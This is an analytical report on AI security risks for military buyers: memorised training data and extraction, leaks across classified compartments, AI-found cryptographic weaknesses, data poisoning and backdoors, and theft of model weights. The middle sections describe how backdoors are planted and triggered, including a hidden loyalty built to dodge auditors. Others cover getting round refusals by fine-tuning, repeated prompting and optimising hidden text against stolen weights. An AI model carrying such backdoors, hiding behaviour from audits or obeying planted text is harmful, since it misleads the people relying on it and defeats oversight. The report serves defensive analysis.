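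Extraction means getting the passage back out of the model. Someone supplies its opening words or a description of it, and the model repeatedly adds the most likely next word, based on the text so far.

A model's chance of reciting a whole passage is the product of its chances of getting each word right. If it gives each word of a 50-word passage a probability of 99%, it will recite the passage correctly about 61% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times). At 90% per word, the chance is about one in 200. At that rate, a user who asks 500 times has about a 92% chance of getting the correct passage at least once, although they would still have to recognise it among hundreds of wrong versions.

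Researchers have mostly measured memorisation with books, because they can check a model's output against the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (2025) tested 17 models with downloadable weights on 50 books. The amount memorised varied by book and model, but the researchers could reconstruct a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

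Commercial services have safeguards meant to stop models from reproducing their training text, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested whether they work. The researchers recovered 95.8% of one book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These figures cover a single book and 2025 models, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. GPT-4.1 may also have memorised more than 4% of the book, because a model that refuses partway through gets a low score however much it has memorised.

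A model is probably much less likely to reproduce a whole classified report word for word than to reproduce a bestselling novel. Many copies and quotations of the novel are online, so its text appears repeatedly in the training data, whereas the report might appear there once.

A spy rarely needs a whole report, since the name of a source may be enough. The same name or code word can recur in hundreds of reports, which makes a model more likely to memorize it. Fine-tuning a model for one customer can add to this risk because it uses a much smaller collection of text than the original training, and developers often run through it several times.

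Fine-tuning a model can also make it reproduce text that it learned earlier. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. Given only descriptions of what happened in the text, the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning material, with verbatim stretches of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce books by other authors.

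The books were therefore already stored in the models' weights, and the safeguards had only kept the models from reciting them. This is a risk for a military that wants customised models. One office could take a model trained on classified reports, fine-tune it on harmless writing exercises, and end up with a version that recites the reports more readily. The effect seen with novels may not occur with intelligence reports, but an agency would need to test for it after every round of fine-tuning.

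### The plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models such as Claude were already answering questions about classified material, but training them on it would be new.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* outlines the plan as a US defence official described it. The training would use a copy of the model in a data centre accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using secret data, the department would test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition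 models and commercially available data.

The plan is reasonably careful. Training in a government-approved building keeps the documents off the company's ordinary systems, so the weaknesses described in the previous section would not expose them directly. The trial run also matters, because nobody should accept the risk of putting secrets into a model before knowing that the model gets better. However, results from satellite pictures may not carry over to written reports, which contain the names.

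Owning the data does not fully protect it, because the copy of the model trained on it retains some of its contents. The Pentagon would have to treat that copy's weights as secret at the level of the most sensitive document used in training, and the weights could never return to the developer's own servers, even for repairs. This removes much of the convenience of working with a commercial supplier, whose engineers normally improve a model by studying it closely. A company might reasonably ask to keep some lessons from the training, such as which settings worked best or where the model made mistakes, but somebody would have to check that these revealed no secrets.

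Vincent's September report that "military-tuned" models were in use doesn't mean that the classified training had begun. The models available on GenAI.mil are for unclassified work, and a company can adapt a model to military jargon and paperwork without using any classified information.

### When one office's secrets turn up in another's answers

Critics of the plan worried most about secrets leaking within the military. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, each with a list of people who may see it. Even someone with a very high clearance can't read a compartment without being on its list. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model trained on secrets might reveal, for example, an agent's name to military users who lacked the clearance for it, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the plan.

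Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the software company Unstructured, made the same point to German (2026) in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. In his example, an Iraq analyst who should not have access to reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology asks the model outright for the sources' names, but a more innocent question could also do damage.

Suppose an agency trains one model on two compartments of secret reports, one on Iraq and one on China. An analyst asks the model a legitimate question about where a militia in Iraq got its new missiles. The China reports mention that a certain factory sent a shipment on March 3, which the agency learned from a source inside the factory. The model includes the factory and the date in its answer, and the analyst puts them in a paper for 200 readers. If the paper reaches Beijing, investigators there can look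 for the source among the people who knew the date, and there may be only four of them.

The analyst has broken no rule and may not realise that anything went wrong. The agency's records won't show the leak, because they track who opened which document and nobody opened one. The model could also reveal a secret without stating it. If it keeps advising against a strike on a particular house, a thoughtful reader may work out that someone useful lives there.

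One remedy is to train a separate model for each compartment. The Iraq model would not be trained on information about the Chinese factory, so no question could get that information out of it. But it also couldn't connect the factory to an Iraqi militia, which is the kind of link an agency hopes AI will find.

The number of models also grows quickly, because some people belong to several compartments and would want a model trained on information from all of them. Ten compartments can be combined in 1,023 ways. Even if staff used only 30 of those combinations, the agency would have to train, test and protect 30 models, and do it all again whenever it moved to a newer model. Emil Michael told Vincent that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". An agency that had fine-tuned 30 versions of Claude before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic would have had to start over with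 another company's model.

The other main remedy is to keep secrets out of the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a general model looks up information instead of being trained on it. The documents stay in a secure library, indexed by meaning so that a search can find a relevant passage even if its wording differs from the question's. When an analyst asks about missiles, the system searches only the documents that analyst may read and gives the model the best passages along with the question. German reports that such systems are often set to erase questions and answers after each session.

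The system has to check permissions before the model sees any documents. If the system gives the model every document and tells it to withhold some, the only protection is the model's refusals, which the book experiments show are unreliable.

Retrieval also makes the model less useful. The model works from a handful of passages, so it does badly on questions whose answers are spread over thousands of reports. It won't pick up the habits of thought that an experienced analyst gets from reading everything. It can't connect information about Iraq with information about China for a user who is allowed to read only the Iraq files. The system also depends on correct labels, so if a clerk files the factory report in the wrong library, the system will show it to the wrong people.

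Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but feed it too little and "it can't do its job". Nobody in German's account quantifies how much usefulness is lost with retrieval. Several of the people quoted also sell retrieval systems, so they have reason to make training on secrets sound dangerous and their own products sound sufficient. Still, 14,000 teams at 27 US government agencies had subscriptions to one of these products, Ask Sage, in April.

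For most work, retrieval seems better than training on classified data while AI companies remain this easy to break into. A thief who copies a model's weights or an engineer who repairs it cannot extract a secret the model never learned. Training on classified data might be worth the risk for a narrow task inside a single compartment, such as recognising one type of submarine from its sound, where a test can show a clear gain and everyone who uses the model is already allowed to see all the data.

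### Secrets that the companies discover themselves

In late 2026, AI companies turned out to hold secrets that their own models had found, not ones they had received under a contract. These were weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, bank transfers and software updates from eavesdroppers and forgers.

At first Anthropic published such results. In July it described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, so there was little reason to hide them.

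VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

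The New York Times had already reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*, which relays the Times report, says the agency wanted any further work restricted to "a small, dedicated team" that coordinated closely with it. The same page cites a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard that protects websites and online banking, and an earlier report that OpenAI had walled off its cryptography research from the rest of the company.

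*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week in which the public learned of all this. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption. The same day, the government said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply.

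In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

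It is unclear whether anyone paused, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied. The statement argues, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as a sign that the work was continuing.

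A method for breaking encryption could expose military information that no AI company ever held. Protothema describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which intelligence services record encrypted messages they can't yet read and wait for a way to decrypt them. A state that stole the right method could begin decrypting years of stored messages. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows which cryptography is affected, and the military may protect its most secret networks differently. But plenty of useful military information, such as a contractor's emails about spare parts, travels over the ordinary internet.

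Such a method is also much easier to steal than a model. A description of a mathematical attack might be 20 pages long. If outgoing data were capped at one megabyte a second, sending it out would take about a second, while sending a large model's weights would take days. The best protection is probably for very few people to know the method.

VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, which is a fair worry about companies that largely police their own security. The NSA's reported request for a small team therefore makes sense, and it would disrupt the research much less than a full stop. The companies reasonably object that if Chinese researchers are close to the same discovery, a pause in America would mainly deprive defenders of a warning. But that is a reason to continue the research, which a team of 12 can do. The NSA's own motives are mixed because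 it breaks codes as well as making them, so it may want a weakness to stay secret for longer than the public would like.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, with the most critical ones earlier. The move will protect messages sent after it, but not those a foreign service has already recorded. Those messages will remain a risk for as long as their contents matter, which in military affairs can be decades.

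Turning down military contracts would not have prevented any of this. The Pentagon was already excluding Anthropic from its systems when the company reported its findings, and Anthropic would have been just as attractive a target if it had never sold to the Pentagon.

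## How a model can be tampered with before the military receives it

A sealed network can't undo tampering that happened before a model arrived. The developer builds the model outside that network, over many months, from public text, contractors' work and other people's code. The people guarding the network have no reason to stop the finished file, because it comes from the supplier they expect.

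Security specialists call protection against this kind of interference "integrity", as opposed to secrecy. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity gets much less attention than secrecy. RAND's scale is consistent with this, since it covers only theft. Reaching a higher RAND level would still help prevent tampering, because the controls that stop a thief from copying the weights also make it harder for an intruder to change them.

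### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants it to learn. It works because the model learns from whatever text the developer feeds in, no matter who wrote it or why.

Some poisoning would be easy to notice. If an attacker made the model worse, its test scores would drop. If they gave it a general slant in favour of the Chinese government, a tester could find it by asking many political questions.

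A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, which makes it harder to find. The trigger might be an odd word, a file name or, for a model that reads images, a mark on a vehicle. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally in testing but fails to engage any target carrying a certain marking. If a trigger were a random string of six lower-case letters, a tester who was guessing would have about 309 million strings to try.

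### From training data to the installed copy

The table follows a model from its first training data to the military's computers.

| Step | Who could interfere | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and code | Anyone who can post online | Filters that remove low-quality pages |
| Contractors' ratings and sample answers | Contractors, or a spy who gets a job as one | Vetting by the contracting firm, screening of the examples |
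| Code libraries | Anyone who can alter code that the company uses | Code review, malware scans |
| Training | Employees, or intruders using their accounts | Limits on access, logs, saved copies from each stage |
| Fine-tuning for the military | Company engineers, or whoever prepares the examples | Staff clearances, review of a much smaller set of data |
| The finished file | Anyone who can swap it on the way | Checksum and digital signature |
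| Updates | Anyone from the earlier steps, again | Tests by the cloud provider and the Pentagon |

At the first step, an outsider has a small chance of getting any one page through, but can try many times. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text left in a website's comment section would end up in training data. They inserted comments into stored copies of web pages, without posting anything online. About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled had comments. The inserted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the standard filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large open training collection.

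At that rate, getting 250 planted pages into the data would take a little under 200,000 attempts. The estimate is probably high, because it treats every comment section as open to the attacker.

The contractors may be an easier route for a spy. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check this later training data less carefully than web data, because they expect attacks from the internet more than from their own workforce. Outside firms vetted the people on Anthropic's feedback platforms loosely, so an intelligence officer could presumably have got a job there and spent a year submitting ratings that were slightly wrong in a consistent direction. It is unclear whether that would work on a large commercial model.

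The most familiar form of tampering is malicious code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), an attacker can hide malware in a model's files so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. Ordinary security tools look for this malware, and they are much better at finding malicious code than any available tool is at finding malicious weights.

An intruder on the training computers could edit the weights directly, but a crude edit can make the model suddenly worse at predicting text. Developers can spot the drop because they save copies of the model throughout training and record how well each one does. A careful intruder would instead add poisoned data and let training change the weights.

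A checksum is a short code calculated from the whole model file, so if anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. A digital signature shows that the code came from the company. Together they are a good defence against someone swapping the model on its way to the Pentagon, but they don't protect against earlier poisoning, because the company would unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

A signature also can't protect the buyer from the supplier. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government argued that the company might "preemptively alter the behavior of its model", according to a court filing quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Anthropic could in principle do this before delivery, but so could OpenAI, Google or xAI, and nothing suggests that any of them has.

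Every update repeats all of these steps. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes. This helps if the military discovers that a model is bad, but it doesn't undo the model's work. If a backdoored agent had spent nine months writing software for a logistics system, the flaws it introduced would remain after the agent was replaced, and somebody would have to check all of the software.

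### How many planted documents a backdoor needs

In 2025, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute published the largest poisoning experiment up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These taught the models to produce gibberish whenever the input contained a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

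The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Most people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of documents needed stays constant as models grow, adding more clean text gives little protection.

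The 250 documents in the study taught models to produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to teach, and an analyst who got a page of it would notice immediately. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a military model misidentify a target. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier research had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or get around safeguards.

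The models had also not been through the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives this training. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, but they had inserted those backdoors late, by fine-tuning.

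In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the web text used to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's website when it encountered the trigger.

The backdoor survived, and the largest model ran the command in 92.7% of test cases when given the stronger of two triggers. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger, so a buyer who checked only the model's abilities would have found nothing wrong.

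The 92.7% is the share of test cases in which the command appeared at least once in 32 runs. If every run had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8% per run would produce that figure. Counting successes this way is a fair measure of the danger from an agent that thousands of people use every day, but a poor guide to whether a backdoor would work at a particular time.

The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared in 1.4% of cases. That run used the weaker trigger, so the stronger one might work better with so few documents.

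The stronger trigger was strong because it was a type of folder name that would already exist on the victim's computer. The weaker one was an odd string of characters that the attacker had to get into the model's input, which is hard to do on a sealed classified network. But military networks are full of names that an outsider could guess and use as triggers, such as those of commands, places and weapons.

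Isolation defeats this backdoor, since a computer with no internet connection can't download the attacker's program. It would not stop a backdoor that works through the model's answers, for example by putting a flaw in code or leaving a line out of an intelligence summary. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and did not show that an attacker could plant a backdoor that flexible.

It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor got stronger as the models got bigger. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After further training on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the larger ones kept less than 15%. The results may differ because Hu's team planted a fixed command and Graf's a vague preference. Neither team tested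 models close in size to those the Pentagon buys.

### Whether anyone would notice

Researchers got noticeably better at finding backdoors in 2026, mostly in small models.

Microsoft's scanner, released in February, works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Given the right prompt, they will often reproduce pieces of those examples, including the trigger. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so a tester doesn't have to guess it exactly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

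The scanner is less reliable when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied the scanner's sampling step to a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger.

Another method compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method caught every backdoor tested, but at first also flagged two clean models that had been trained slightly differently. A correction removed those false alarms. A defence department would also have difficulty telling backdoors from harmless differences in training, because it would need several models it knew were clean for comparison.

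Testers who see only a model's answers do much worse at finding backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried two such methods on six backdoored models, and in one of the six, neither method found anything. The better method found a trigger in about 2% of its attempts.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made tampering harder to detect by dropping the fixed trigger. They trained models to encourage people with extreme views to act on them whenever this would help one particular politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out. Auditors who questioned the models never found it, even when they knew the circumstances that set it off. Auditors who knew the politician's name found it at most 17% of the time.

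Another AI model that read the training data picked out the poisoned examples, but these made up at least 3% of the data in the tests, and web text might contain only one bad page in a million. Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack in which a checking model could not filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

The Pentagon would struggle to use some of these methods. It could scan the weights of a model on its own network if the contract allows this, and anyone can scan an open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron. But only the developer can search its training data, and an intruder inside the company could study the developer's filters and write poisoned data to get past them.

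Hu and colleagues think the more practical defence is to watch what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to run a command, and software can block that command or ask a person to approve it. This works well for actions but doesn't help much when the harm is bad advice, because no filter can detect that an assessment of an enemy's strength is too low. Claude Gov's monitoring can't intervene, so it would not block a command.

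### The case against commercial models

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, has made the broadest argument that this risk should worry defence departments. Armed forces already require critical equipment to be traceable, which means that someone must be able to document every component and where it came from. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial AI models can't meet this requirement, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of web text by unknown authors and on the judgements of large numbers of contract workers. Since nobody can trace all of this material, nobody can guarantee that it is clean, and a military that uses such a model gives its enemies more ways to attack. *Mind the Gap* suggests that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models.

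Khlaaf and West (2025) add in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a weakness in a commercial model carries over to a military system built on it. They also think the usual tests prove very little. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, while AI companies test general skills such as solving puzzles, which are weak evidence of how well a model will choose targets.

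Researchers have demonstrated some of this by poisoning small models through web text and through fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues showed that one harmful backdoor could survive the later training. The point about labour in *Mind the Gap* has also held up well. Two years after the paper, Anthropic's account of its feedback platforms described much the same kind of workforce.

Other parts are inference. Souly and colleagues note that spies could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning through the web. Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor that does something militarily useful in a model as large as those the Pentagon buys. Khlaaf and colleagues called these routes of attack "undetectable", which was too strong, given how many backdoors researchers caught in 2026.

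Traceability would also help less than claimed. A complete list of sources would be very useful after someone found a backdoor, because the developer could remove the bad pages and search for others by the same author. But the list would not show that any page was harmless, since an attacker's page can also have a well-documented address.

Ordinary military software has the same weakness. It contains open-source code written by unvetted volunteers, and attackers have got into it through trusted suppliers. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a signed update to network software from the company SolarWinds, and several US government departments installed it. So commercial AI adds to a risk that armed forces already accept.

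The main difference is that a tampered model is harder to repair than tampered software. Engineers who suspect a program can read its code, remove the malicious lines and rebuild it. A model consists of billions of numbers rather than readable code, so the safe remedy may be to train a new one. But malicious code does the same thing every time, while a poisoned model's trigger may fail more often than it works. A spy who needs a dependable result would probably still attack ordinary software.

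Khlaaf and West don't weigh one advantage that a model shared with the public has over a military-only model. Millions of people use the commercial versions, and many researchers try to break them, so a clumsy backdoor has a good chance of being found before a military user encounters it. This advantage disappears if only military users would type the trigger.

### Known cases

The clearest real case of tampering involved a civilian model. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users get past the model's safeguards. The researcher acted alone and didn't break into anything. However, weakening a model's refusals is easier than making it lie about one subject, and many people get past refusals with clever prompts anyway.

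Small Wars Journal (2026) compares data poisoning with the attacks on Ukraine's power grid by Sandworm, a hacking group that the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence. The comparison suggests who might try data poisoning, but the journal does not describe a poisoned military model.

No public report describes tampering with a model that a company delivered to a military. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A government that found a backdoor in a model on a classified network would have good reasons to keep it secret, including the chance to feed the attacker false information. Tampering could also go unnoticed, because models make plenty of mistakes without it. If a model failed to spot a missile launcher in drone footage, the operators would most likely treat it as an ordinary error, and they would usually be right.

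A simpler explanation for the silence may also be that tampering is unattractive to attackers. Poisoning public data is unreliable because the attacker can't control which pages survive the filters or what the model learns from them. A state that already had access to an AI company's computers might prefer to copy the weights and leave the model alone, since tampering would add a risk of discovery.

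## What a thief gains by stealing a model

A spy can already use most commercial models by opening an account, often under a false name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that did this with Claude. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used Claude to send deceptive emails, rebuild its malware whenever security software began to recognise it, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts.

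But the group was using Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could see what it was doing and cut it off. If the group had run a stolen copy of Claude on its own machines, Anthropic would have known nothing.

### Running a model without its developer

Someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who legally downloads an open model. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans no longer apply. Whoever holds an open model's weights can often easily remove its trained refusals too, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

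GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, shows how much protection a developer can add around a model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. So it also matters that OpenAI monitors high-risk users and applies stricter limits to their accounts. A thief running a stolen copy could try a thousand times without being monitored or limited.

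A thief still needs expensive specialised chips to run the largest models. China has a large and growing shortage of computing power, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. That shortage would seriously hinder a company that wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, but it would matter much less to an intelligence service with a few hundred hackers.

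A thief who has the weights can also work out how to mislead the model. They can calculate how each change in wording would shift its answer and test thousands of versions in private, while someone who can only send it messages has to guess which wording will work. If a defence department uses the same model or a closely related one, wording that misleads the stolen copy may also mislead the department's. An enemy could adjust a hidden sentence until the stolen copy reliably left one army unit out of its summaries, then plant documents containing that sentence where the department's analysts would collect them.

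### What the newest models can do without safeguards

A test that AISI published on December 1, 2026 approximates a thief's situation, because the models ran without their safeguards against hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the target, a simulated company network named Zero Energy, the institute's hardest so far. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

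Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the fictional company, which does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate parts for office work, administration and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software watches the computers for signs of attack. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login. It had to take over the administrator's account in the research part, and AISI gave it no other guidance.

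| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score doesn't prove that it never fails, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would win 12 times in a row in about one series out of 20. A spy could still use a model that occasionally fails.

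The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. No human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows's security features, and the network had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not show a model could evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports. Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

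The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra before AISI published its results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but barely better at evading detection, where it scored 52% against Sol's 51%. A military network that people monitor around the clock should therefore do better than Zero Energy did, but a small drone-parts company with nobody on duty at night might not.

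At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, which is trivial for a state. The main reason to steal such a model is therefore to make those attempts without safeguards and without the developer watching, rather than to save money.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A stolen model is only worth having while it is better than the models the thief could download for free. Suppose the best open models are three months behind the best closed ones in general ability.

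The measured gap in hacking is longer than that. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the same figure in October. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Barry used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

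The table shows how long a thief's advantage over everyone else would last if open models stayed three months behind in general ability and six to seven months behind in hacking.

| When the thief copies the model | Advantage in general ability | Advantage in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before release | 9 months | 12–13 months |
| On release day | 3 months | 6–7 months |
| Three months after release | None | 3–4 months |
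| Eight months after release | None | None |

Stealing an eight-month-old model is hardly worth the risk. Free models can already do some of what people fear from stolen ones. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

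The gap between the models is wider on hard targets than the average suggests. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED story. DeepSeek's open model met 73% of the objectives, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81%. In the harder scenario, which required going through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. The difference would barely matter to a criminal attacking a badly protected firm, but it probably would to a state attacking a defence ministry.

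The gap could also change. AISI cautioned that its July estimate does not predict whether open models will match the big jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027. A government may have access to better models than its companies publish, which would make a stolen one less useful to it.

A thief gains the most by stealing a model before its release. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI delayed the release, tightened its security and paused some internal use, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*. A thief who copied Astra then would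 have had it before almost any defender did.

Defenders benefit from getting a model before attackers do. Mediafax reports on a study of 13 large American firms that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese firms without access, and about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. The second figure is probably fairer. If a thief stole the model before release, defenders would lose much of that head start.

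Stealing one of the unreleased models could also end the secrecy around the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026, because the thief might be able to get the model to find them again.

Someone who steals a model saves the cost of training it, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars. But the copy doesn't improve, and open models will probably catch up with it within about a year. An intruder who stays in the company's network and can copy each new model is therefore much more dangerous than one who steals a single copy.

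### What a customised military version would reveal

A version adapted for a defence department would be worth stealing for different reasons. Its general abilities would be about the same as the public model's. It would refuse fewer requests, but that would mainly save a thief the work of removing the public model's refusals.

A stolen copy of a customised model could show what the department wanted from it. A thief who also had the public version could ask both the same questions and compare the answers. If the customised version knew far more about one type of coastal radar, somebody in the department had presumably asked for that. If it still confused two kinds of missile launcher, an enemy would know which one to build more of. The thief might also infer what work the customer had in mind from the questions that only the customised version answers. In Claude Gov's case, this would probably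 only add detail to the permitted uses already made public in court papers.

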